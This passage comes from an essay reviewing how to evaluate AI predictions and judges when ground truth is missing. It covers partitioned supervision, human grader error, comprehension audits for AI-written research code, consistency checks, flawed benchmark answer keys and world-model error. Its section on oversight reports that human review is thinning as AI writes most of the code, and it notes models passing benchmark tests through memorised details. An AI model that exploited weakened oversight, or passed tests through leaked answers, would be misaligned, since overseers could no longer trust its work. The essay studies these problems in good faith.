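The methods so far require people who can tell whether an answer is right. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but may be sure it isn't a heart disease. Each such judgement rules out one answer, and enough of them make it possible to estimate a model's accuracy.

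Suppose each question has *K* options and one is correct. For each question, someone picks an option at random and asks the specialist responsible for that option whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the answer is known. If the specialist says no, the option is ruled out, and each of the *K* − 1 wrong options is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

Let *A* be the model's accuracy. A model that answers correctly never gives the ruled-out option. A model that answers wrongly, which happens with probability 1 − *A*, has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and there is a 1 in *K* − 1 chance that it is the one the specialist ruled out. The rate *r* at which the model gives a ruled-out answer is therefore

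$$r = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = 1-(K-1)\,r$$

If there are four options and the model gives a ruled-out answer 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Yin and colleagues write the formula in terms of *q*, the rate at which the model avoids the ruled-out option:

$$\hat A = (K-1)\,\hat q-(K-2)$$

Substituting *q* = 1 − *r* gives the same result. With *q* at 0.9, it is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

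Ruling out one option conveys less than giving the answer, so one needs more labels. To match the precision of *n* known answers, the number of ruled-out options has to be

$$n\left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)$$

This is about 3.9 for each known answer with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. The method therefore takes much more work when there are many options and the model is inaccurate.

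Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on standard benchmarks, mostly with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 78.0% when measured with the full answer key. Estimates from samples of 300 ruled-out options averaged 77.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining 300 known answers with nine times as many ruled-out options also gave 78.0%, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. Most of this precision came from the known answers, since estimates from them alone had a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

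A second experiment had a model classify Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Its accuracy was 19% when estimated from known answers and 11% when estimated from ruled-out options. The second estimate had an estimated standard deviation of about 16 points, which fell to about 6 when the dataset grew from 496 reports to 3,269. Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out options as a training signal for programs that search for better ways of combining language models. The resulting systems outperformed several designed by hand, although Yin and colleagues reported the better of two versions of the signal for each system.

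No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from questions with known answers. The results therefore confirm the formula and show how noisy it is, but don't show how reliably a cardiologist can exclude heart disease.

That reliability matters. Suppose that, with four options and a model that is right 70% of the time, specialists wrongly say no in 10% of the cases where the answer really is theirs. Some of the model's correct answers will then be ruled out, and the formula will put its accuracy at about 64%. The random choice of option matters even more. If experts instead ruled out the most tempting wrong answer, and the model's mistakes were always that answer, the model would give a ruled-out answer 30% of the time and the formula would put its accuracy at 10%. Yin and colleagues warn against collecting labels this way, and acknowledge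 that the method doesn't suit open-ended questions that are hard to turn into a list of options.

### How often the inspectors are wrong

Both methods treat human verdicts as the truth. In the example of the 200 checks, suppose the model's true accuracy is 75%, but the human checkers miss one in five of its wrong answers. They will pass 80% of the outputs, the same share as the judge, so the measured bias will be zero and the corrected estimate will stay at 80%. More checks by the same people would only make this wrong figure look more precise.

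*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives some idea of how often people err when grading is easy. Two of its authors graded 235 responses to questions with known answers and agreed on 95.7% of them. At least one of them must have been wrong on the other 4.3%, and that is a lower limit because both could have made the same mistake on responses where they agreed. The machine judge agreed with one author 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%, so the authors agreed with each other more often than with the judge.

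People probably make more mistakes on hard outputs when they have no answer to compare them with. Their error rate on these outputs is difficult to measure because someone has to know which verdicts are wrong, so the usual evidence is disagreement between evaluators. *EuroExec* acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers, though it still considers human evaluation the best way to assess open-ended tasks. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human annotations may no longer be a reliable ground truth for assessing judges, and that judges trained on human verdicts inherit the annotators' biases.

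This doesn't make machine judges better by default. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and the machine grades differed substantially from the examining committee's. The committee's members had served as judges in such cases, so it would be odd to count the disagreement against them. Giving inspectors outputs with planted faults, like the unlabelled curves suggested earlier for designers, would measure their errors directly, but only for faults that someone already knows how to produce.

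### When there is too much to inspect

Inspectors may also stop looking. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Comments measure attention only indirectly, since a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting.

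Bodkin and colleagues write that they know of no literature on how people could keep up with overseeing AI output as its volume grows, as when AI systems write the code and run the experiments in AI research. Most work on scalable oversight concerns systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. Prediction-powered inference is a partial exception to their claim, because it uses a few human checks to estimate the average accuracy of many outputs. But a laboratory deciding whether to use a particular piece of code needs to know whether that piece is faulty, and it can't learn this from an average accuracy of 99%.

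They propose auditing the people instead of the output. Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. Those people would have to explain it without help from AI. Someone on the team would need to understand the design and code thoroughly and be familiar with the analysis of the results, but nobody would have to explain the model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. If the team failed, it would have to stop developing the contribution and any release that depends on it until it had fixed the failure.

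Auditing only a sample can quickly reveal a widespread problem. If one in ten contributions is work that nobody understands, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is one in a hundred, the chance is 18%. Bodkin and colleagues propose these audits but have not tried them, so it is unclear whether people who can explain a piece of work are also better at finding its faults. As some evidence that weaker understanding goes with weaker debugging, they cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

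The designers of the touch predictions knew what each part was for. When AI systems write most of the code, a team may have nobody who knows this, and an audit of this kind would at least show that the knowledge is missing.

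## When ground truth is missing and what can still be checked

A few human checks can correct a machine judge only if the people checking can find out what is true. Kearney and colleagues could find this out in their bare simulated room. Elsewhere, ground truth can be unavailable for six reasons, but in most of these cases a person or a program can still check something.

### The truth is an average

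If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, neither rain nor a dry day will show whether 70% was right. General value functions (GVFs) have the same problem because their correct value is an expected return, which a single observed return can't confirm.

The remedy is to collect cases. Of the days with a 70% forecast, about 70% should turn out wet. To estimate the true rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, one needs about

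$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

cases. For a rate of 70% and a margin of 10 points, this is 3.84 × 0.21/0.01, or about 81. A margin of 5 points takes 323 cases, and a margin of 1 point takes more than 8,000.

A forecaster who says 70% once a week will have 81 cases in about a year and a half, but collecting 81 cases from an election held every four years would take 324 years. Evaluators usually pool different elections, or elections with other events, and then someone has to decide which cases are comparable.

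A program should count how often it rains after each forecast probability, because a person who sees one wet day after a dry forecast is likely to read too much into it. But the count tests only whether the probabilities match the frequencies. In a city where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who says 70% every morning will pass without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

### Nobody carried out the behaviour

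Suppose a robot has five actions and picks one at random at every step. A prediction concerns what would follow one particular sequence of actions. At ten steps a second, the robot starts that sequence about this often:

| Length of sequence | Steps between occurrences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 | half a second |
| 3 steps | 125 | 12.5 seconds |
| 5 steps | 3,125 | 5 minutes |
| 10 steps | 9.8 million | 11 days |

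Collecting 81 examples of the ten-step sequence would take about two and a half years. This hinders checking more than learning, because a temporal-difference update can use a single matching step, while computing a return requires the whole sequence.

One can give the rare matches extra weight to make up for the misses. But a complete ten-step match then counts 9.8 million times, so the average depends almost entirely on whether one occurred. Jain, Hanna and Precup (2024) show in *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations* that returns weighted in this way are guaranteed a finite variance if the average squared weight of a step is below 1/γ² in every situation, where γ is the discount. If the policy always takes the same one of the five actions, the weight is 5 on a fifth of the steps and 0 on the rest, so its average square is 5. The guarantee then covers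 only discounts below about 0.45, which is a horizon of less than two steps.

Waiting for chance is unnecessary if someone can choose how the robot behaves. White and colleagues had it follow each policy in turn, at a heavy cost in time. Jain and colleagues instead adjust the robot's behaviour so that it spends more steps where returns are unpredictable. For a single prediction, the probability of taking an action is proportional to

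$$\pi(a)\sqrt{M(a)}$$

where π(*a*) is the policy's probability for the action and *M*(*a*) is the variance of the return that follows it. If the policy takes two actions equally often and their variances are 9 and 1, the robot should take the first action 75% of the time. In their experiments, errors fell faster with this method than when the robot followed each policy in turn. It still needs a list of the policies in advance, and it can't help with behaviour that is too dangerous to try.

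### The system has never been there

A robot that learned about touch in an office may have no data from a greenhouse. If so, reweighting its data won't help, because it has no greenhouse examples to give more weight.

Average scores hide this gap. Suppose a world has 400 squares and the robot has stayed in 100 of them. Its squared error is 0.1 in those squares and 1 in the other 300. The average error is 0.1 over the robot's own experience, but 0.775 if every square counts equally. Jain and colleagues used equal weights in their experiments, which they could do only because they had correct values for places the robot seldom or never went.

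Missing data can also look like certainty. Jain and colleagues' method sends the robot where the estimated variance is high, so if the estimates started at zero, the robot might never try a new action. They therefore start every estimate slightly above zero and add some random exploration.

A program can flag an unfamiliar place, as Sherstan and colleagues proposed, and a designer can compare the record with a list of places where people will use the robot. Either check shows where the score doesn't apply. To find out how good the prediction is in one of those places, such as a greenhouse, someone has to run the robot there.

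### The simulator has the answer

A simulated robot can't see what is behind a closed door, but the simulator stores the position of every object, so designers can score the robot's prediction against data the robot never receives.

If the simulated world is small, a program can calculate the correct values exactly. Jain and colleagues did this for a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with the formula

$$V_\pi = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}c_\pi$$

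Here *c* lists the average cumulant for a step from each square, *P* holds the probabilities of moving from each square to every other under the policy, and *I* is the identity matrix. The formula solves one equation for each square. For example, suppose there are only two squares, A and B, and the discount is 0.5. A step from A gives a reading of 0 and leads to B. A step from B gives a reading of 1 and leads to A or B with equal probability. The equations are

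$$V_A = 0.5\,V_B, \qquad V_B = 1 + 0.25\,V_A + 0.25\,V_B$$

and the solution is 0.8 for A and 1.6 for B. The robot doesn't have to take a single step.

The full grid has 400 equations, which are still easy to solve. For worlds with continuous positions, including simulated walking robots, Jain and colleagues ran each policy many times and averaged the returns. If the returns from one starting point have a standard deviation of 1, about 384 runs are enough to estimate their average to within 0.1.

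Ground truth values from a simulator describe the simulation, which may differ from the real world. If the simulated floor is more slippery than the real one, a predicted stopping distance can match the simulator perfectly and still be wrong for the physical robot. Engineers can check for this by measuring a sample of real stops, which takes much less work than testing every prediction on the robot.

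### The outcome arrives years later

Ground truth sometimes takes years to arrive, as with Wei's example of the diet that takes years to test, or a model that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The outcomes may not be known until everyone has stopped using the model. If its developers release a new version every six months, they will have released ten more by the time they can score the first.

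Developers can test a model on old questions instead, if it hasn't learned the answers in training. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 language models about share prices between August and December 2025. They chose that period because it began after the release of GPT-OSS-120B, the OpenAI model they did most of their work on. Several of the other models were trained on data from after the period, so their accuracy may partly reflect knowledge of what happened.

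Short-range predictions can be checked sooner, but a model can be accurate at one range and inaccurate at another. Someone who has only one-year results and wants to rely on the model's five-year forecasts has to argue from those results that the model will also work at five years.

### Experts disagree, or nobody can judge

In medicine, a reference standard is the best available way to decide whether a patient has a condition, and researchers score new tests and predictive models against it. It may be a biopsy, a specialist's reading of a scan or a panel's diagnosis. Two specialists can read the same scan differently, so the ground truth is partly a matter of judgement.

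Even a fairly good reference standard can make a perfect prediction look poor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the standard detects 90% of them and clears 95% of the healthy patients:

| | Standard finds disease | Standard finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 90 | 10 |
| Patient is healthy | 45 | 855 |

A perfect model flags exactly the 100 patients who have the disease. Of the 135 patients labeled as cases under the standard, only 90 have the disease. The model doesn't flag the other 45, so it appears to miss a third of the cases. A model that had learned to repeat the standard's mistakes would appear to miss no cases.

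As with machine judges, adding specialists helps only if they make different mistakes. If three specialists are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. Researchers can also keep the disagreement in the data and score a model on whether its probability matches the share of specialists who would make the diagnosis. That tests how well the model predicts specialists' diagnoses, which may not be what a doctor needs.

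Sometimes waiting resolves the disagreement, as when an untreated disease gets worse. But no later event will show whether a judge was right to think a defendant deserved bail. And some questions are too hard for anyone available to answer, although specialists may still be able to rule answers out, as in the method of Yin and colleagues.

### Cheap to produce, costly to check

Even when people can judge an answer, doing so may take a lot of effort. Wei observes that the effort of checking an answer bears no fixed relation to the effort of producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

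Checking mathematical proofs can take a lot of expert work. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published solutions to. Each system had 24 hours for the whole set, and together they produced 39 proofs. The organisers recruited 30 expert referees to grade the proofs and held a two-day meeting for referees. Two or three referees read each proof, for a total of at least 78 readings.

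For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof was correct or needed only minor revisions. The referees often found that a proof treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A reader who judged such a proof by its overall care would be misled. The proofs' correctness could be determined, but only by about three people per problem who had the time and expertise to work it out.

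Wei proposes doing the laborious work beforehand by preparing an answer key or a set of tests, but people still have to get the key right.

### Answer keys need inspecting too

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. A program runs the model's submitted answer and marks it right or wrong. In May 2026, Epoch announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a new version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

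Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier and removed another 7. If the recorded answers to all 19 were wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the old version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the new version but that models ranked in a similar order. The errors had therefore distorted the scores more than the ranking.

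SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model has to fix a fault, and its solution passes if the project's tests pass. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems for OpenAI, which discarded the bad ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the remaining problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of them, and at least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

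About a third of the 138 had tests that required implementation details the description didn't mention. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Another 19% or so had tests for features the description left out.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI had picked ones that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. But choosing problems this way was unlikely to turn up tests that were too lenient, since models would tend to pass those.

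A flawed answer key can also make success suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the model's written reasoning reproduced details from the software's release notes from memory, including the name of an option that the tests required.

OpenAI recommended another collection, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too, with AI agents doing part of the inspection. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then ran tests and read code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers named as the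 main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

This is good evidence that machines can take over much of the work of inspecting keys. It is weaker evidence about what they miss, because the engineers examined only the tasks that the filter had flagged, not the other 445.

### Checks that need no outcome

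An evaluator can find some errors without an answer key or a known outcome, because predictions about related events must be consistent with one another. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise tomorrow and, asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't. These add up to 115%, so at least one of them is wrong.

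This failure exposes anyone who bets on the model's probabilities to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money in every outcome. Someone who treated the probabilities as fair prices would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the price rises, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they would spend $1.15 to receive $1 and lose 15 cents either way.

Andrews and Sarkar turn this into a score for any number of related events:

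$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

*p* is the model's probability for event *i*, and *b* is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against. *M* is 1 if the event happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. A program finds the bets, with total stakes of at most 1, that make the most money in the worst outcome. In the share example, it stakes half on each side and gains 0.075. That gain equals the smallest correction that would make the answers consistent, which is to lower both by 7.5 points, to 52.5% and 47.5%.

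Inconsistencies in real forecasts can be harder to see. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return would be up to one standard deviation below zero, and 0.3833 that it would be up to one above. It gave 0.8167 for the whole range, although the two parts add up to 0.7833. Each number looks reasonable on its own, so a person who inspected them one at a time would miss the inconsistency.

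*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) had earlier applied the idea to models that may be better than the people judging them. It found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to their record. A person can see that something is wrong in these cases without knowing who is winning the game or whether the defendant should go free. People still have to supply the rules, though, and the rule about bail comes from a view of justice, while the rule about opposites comes from arithmetic.

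These checks suit predictions with distant outcomes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a set of forecasting questions that resolve as late as 2028, and evaluators can already test the answers for consistency. The paper used ten such checks on a small language model before and after training it to forecast. Overall, violations that would allow a guaranteed profit fell by 15%. They fell by 75% for questions about two events both happening, but rose by 46% on the simplest check, which compares predictions for an event and its opposite.

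### Consistent and wrong

Consistency would be a good substitute for ground truth if more consistent forecasters were reliably more accurate. Comparisons across models provide some support for this. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that some checks correlated strongly with accuracy, above all those based on conditional probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy in their 15 models. Accuracy here means the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

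The consistency scores also separated the models much more clearly than the accuracy (Brier) scores did. The least consistent model's guaranteed loss was about 100 times that of the most consistent, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 could be told apart by consistency and 32 by accuracy. A single day's return is mostly luck, which doesn't affect consistency checks because they don't use the return.

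But the correlation may exist only because better models tend to be better at both, so it doesn't show that making a given model more consistent will make it more accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) comes closer to testing that by adjusting a model's probabilities just enough to make them consistent. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of statements with the same meaning. Making two answers agree helps when the better one prevails, but the adjustment doesn't ensure that it will.

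Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are consistent but absurd. A less obvious case is a robot that always gives a probability of 0.1 for touch and 0.9 for no touch. Its predictions pass every consistency check but provide no warning of a wall.

Whether a model passes a consistency check also depends on the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two shares, the guaranteed loss more than doubled for GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Showing the model a news headline about the company also increased it, so an evaluator who chose prompts for consistency alone would withhold the news.

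### A robot that predicts nothing will move

World action models predict both a robot's next actions and what its camera will then show. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the predicted images matched what the camera showed once the robot had carried out the actions. They call this action-state consistency, but it requires knowing the outcome, so it measures accuracy.

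Successful attempts at a task generally scored higher than failed ones. A randomly chosen success had a 77% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen failure for one model and an 88% chance for the other. These figures overstate how well the scores separate successes from failures, because they cover only tasks in which successes scored higher on average.

In other tasks, such as turning on a kitchen tap, failures scored higher. The researchers looked at these attempts and found that the robot had stalled and the model was predicting an almost motionless scene. The scene did stay motionless, so the prediction was nearly perfect. This modern system has the same problem as the tracking estimate of Kearney and colleagues. After noticing the failure, the researchers wrote a measure of how much the scene changes, which a program can apply to every attempt.

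Ruan and colleagues also tried a version that needs no outcome. The model generates eight possible futures, a program averages them, and the robot takes the actions whose predicted future is closest to the average. Success rose from 66.6% to 67.3% on one set of simulated tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on another. The first gain is about eight extra successes in 1,200 attempts, which could easily be chance. The second gain is larger, but each task was attempted only ten times.

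Choosing by agreement can fail when most of the predictions share the same mistake. If seven of the eight futures show a motionless scene and one shows the tap turning, the program will pick a motionless one. Ruan and colleagues could measure the gain from trying all eight and comparing the results, but only in the first simulator, where success reached 68.0%. The second can't save a state and return to it, so even in that simulator the outcomes of the untried actions were missing.

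### How many predictions ever meet an outcome

How serious the problem is depends on how often each of these situations occurs. Experiments with laboratory robots include both extremes. Modayil and colleagues could observe the outcomes of all their predictions, most of them within seconds, whereas White and colleagues later asked about random policies that nobody ran.

The operators of a deployed system could find out where it lies between these extremes by logging, for each prediction, how long the outcome took to arrive or why none did. If 95 predictions in 100 had an outcome within a day, programs could do most of the scoring, and designers could spend their time on the other five and on what the predictions are for. If only five in 100 did, Kearney and colleagues would be right about that system. Those five wouldn't be a random sample, so a good score on them would be poor evidence about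 the rest.

The log would also have to record which predictions people or programs acted on, since acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check. If a robot stops because it predicts it will hit a wall, nobody can observe whether it would have.

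## Whether accurate predictions are the useful ones

Suppose a system has to choose between two options that are truly worth 80 and 100. One model predicts 50 and 200, and another predicts 95 and 90:

| | Option A | Option B | Average error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 80 | 100 | | B |
| First model | 50 | 200 | 65 | B |
| Second model | 95 | 90 | 12.5 | A |

The second model's predictions are more accurate for both options but lead to the wrong choice. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with the same true values, but the predictions here are made up for illustration.

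The second model chooses wrongly because its prediction is 15 too high for A and 10 too low for B, a combined error of 25, which is more than the true difference of 20. The first model's errors are much larger, but they increase the predicted difference between the two options. If both predictions were 1,000 too high, the choice would still be right. Accuracy guarantees the right choice only if every error is smaller than half the true difference between the options, which is 10 in this example.

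How much designers need to inspect depends on how often a less accurate estimate is the useful one, as with the square pulse. If models with lower error usually lead to better decisions, a program can do most of the evaluation wherever outcomes are available. Otherwise, cases like the square pulse are typical, and designers need to inspect more.

### Preserving only what a decision needs

In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. Before the current wave of world models, researchers in this field trained models to predict the next step and found that the models' accuracy was often uncorrelated with how well the system performed. They call this objective mismatch. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review that work in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* and argue that developers of video-generating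 world models have run into the same problem.

Accurate predictions may not be useful, partly because a model's capacity is limited. A model that was accurate about everything would support good decisions, but no real model is, and training for overall accuracy can use up capacity on details that don't affect any decision. Errors also matter more in some places than in others. Yang and colleagues give the example of a program that has to walk along the edge of a cliff on a grid. If its model is wrong about the squares beside the path, the program may fall, but errors about a distant corner it never visits do no harm.

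Another cause is that a planner picks the option with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick options the model overestimates. Suppose 99 options are each worth 50 and the model predicts all of them exactly, while the hundredth is worth 0 and the model predicts 100. The average error is 1, but the planner always chooses the worst option. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring the difference between the predicted and real value of the chosen option, which is 100 here. Among roughly forty works that use world models for robots and similar systems, they found essentially none that reported it.

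Grimm and colleagues gave a precise account of what a model has to preserve, which they called value equivalence. It uses the operation *T* from the Bellman error (the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, averaged under a policy). Write *T̃* for the same operation in the learned model. The model is value equivalent to the environment if

$$\tilde T_\pi v = T_\pi v \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ in } \Pi \text{ and every value function } v \text{ in } \mathcal{V}$$

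"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" defines a model as value equivalent to the environment if both give the same Bellman updates for every policy in a set Π and every value function in a set 𝒱. These sets contain the policies and value functions that someone cares about. A model can meet this condition without predicting a single event correctly. Suppose that driving forward takes a robot to room X or room Y with equal probability, but the model predicts that it always ends up in room Z. If there is no reward on the way and the discount is 1, the model still gives the correct update for this action whenever the value of Z is the average of the values of X and Y.

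| | Room X | Room Y | Room Z | True average | Model's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Second task | 0 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The model always mispredicts the robot's position. It still gives the exact value of driving forward for the first task, but not for the second. The more policies and value functions one includes, the fewer models qualify.

MuZero, a program that reached superhuman play in Go, chess and Atari games, plans with a learned model built around values. Its success is strong evidence that a model can be useful without predicting everything. But *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) cites an analysis that found MuZero's model was accurate on the kinds of play it had learned from and generalized poorly to unfamiliar policies.

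The best argument for ordinary accuracy is that general value functions are supposed to be useful for tasks nobody has thought of yet, so nobody can say which policies and value functions belong in Π and 𝒱. Only a model that is accurate about everything is safe for every task.

### Equal errors and unequal success

Wang and colleagues tested how much the location of an error matters, using a simulated 8-by-8 grid. A program has 60 steps to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal. Without mistakes, this takes 11 to 13 steps. Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six of them matter for the task: two for the program's position, two for the key's position, one for whether the program is carrying the key and one for whether the door is open. The other six describe two distracting objects, a colour and a switch that flips at every step.

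Every model worked with the same planner. In the main comparison, the planner used the model to simulate all 256 sequences of four actions and looked up the exact value of the situation at the end of each one. It then carried out the first action of the best sequence and started again. The planner read only the six relevant numbers.

The researchers built 48 models by taking the true rules and adding random noise, with separate amounts for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. They could therefore move error from one group to the other while keeping the total about the same. They scored each model with

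$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

where *ŝ* is the predicted value of number *j* after *t* steps, *s* is the true value, and *H* is 10 steps. If all twelve weights *w* are equal, this is the total error. If the weights are zero for the irrelevant numbers, it is what Wang and colleagues call decision-relevant prediction error. For example, a squared error of 0.6 in one number adds 0.05 to the total error, whichever number it is. With equal weights on the six relevant numbers, it adds 0.1 to the decision-relevant error if the number matters and nothing if it doesn't.

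| Noise added to | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers, four times as much | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| Relevant numbers, and a little to irrelevant ones | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

The total error is never zero because one of the distracting objects jumps at random. The second and fourth models have almost the same total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. The third has twelve times the total error of the fourth but succeeds far more often.

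Wang and colleagues also measured rank correlation, which compares how the models rank by error with how they rank by success. It is −1 if the model with less error always does better, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Across these 48 models and seven neural networks they trained, it was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error.

The result follows partly from the setup, because the planner never reads the irrelevant numbers and so noise in them cannot affect its choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant information "by definition". The weak correlation for total error also depends on the mixture of models they chose. Among the eight models with no noise in the irrelevant numbers, a model with lower total error never did worse than one with higher total error, and the same is true at every other level of irrelevant noise.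 Total error is therefore a good guide when models differ mainly in their errors on the relevant numbers, but a poor one when they differ mainly in irrelevant noise. The experiment can't show which case is more common among models people train in practice.

The seven neural networks should be better evidence on that, but neither error score reliably predicted how well they did. The rank correlation between error and success was +0.43 for both scores, so if anything, the networks with more error did better. With only seven networks, chance could easily produce a correlation this large. The individual cases are more informative. One network, trained to predict only the relevant numbers, had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven but succeeded 4% of the time, while the network with the highest error on both scores succeeded 70% of the time.

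Wang and colleagues explain the first case by drift. To predict further ahead, the network uses its own predictions as input. If it isn't trained on the numbers irrelevant to the task, these inputs soon become unlike any in its data.

Another network, trained only on random movements, never reached the goal. Those movements rarely included picking up the key, and the network didn't learn that doing so changes the carrying number from 0 to 1. At the moment of pickup it predicted 0.19, too low for the imagined door to open. Its average error for the carrying number was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network that usually succeeded. A plot of one attempt showed the program moving back and forth near the wall for all 60 steps without touching the key. As with the touch predictions in Minecraft, the failure was apparent from the behaviour but not from the average error.

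A grid of 64 squares is much simpler than the images from a robot's camera. Yu and colleagues cite two larger comparisons, WorldArena and RoboWM-Bench, which test world models that generate video. In WorldArena, the models' ranking by visual quality didn't match their ranking by usefulness for tasks such as planning. In RoboWM-Bench, video quality didn't reliably predict whether a robot could carry out what the video showed. But a video can look realistic and still show the wrong outcome, so these results are better evidence against judging models by appearance than against judging them by prediction error.

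### Agents that learned from the wrong outcomes

Developers also train language models to predict the effects of their actions, expecting this to help the models act better. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the predictions have to be accurate for this to work.

One experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. In training, the model read a situation and an action and predicted what the game would print next. It earned a reward of 1 if its prediction was close enough in meaning to a target text, and 0 otherwise. The target was the true next text for one version of the model, and text from a different moment in the game for a second. A third version was rewarded by coin flip, whatever it predicted.

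Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged 1,200 new predictions from each version. It had the true next text for comparison, which avoids the worst problems of machine judges. The researchers also had each version attempt every task 64 times, choosing from a list of possible actions:

| Training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
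|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True outcomes | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
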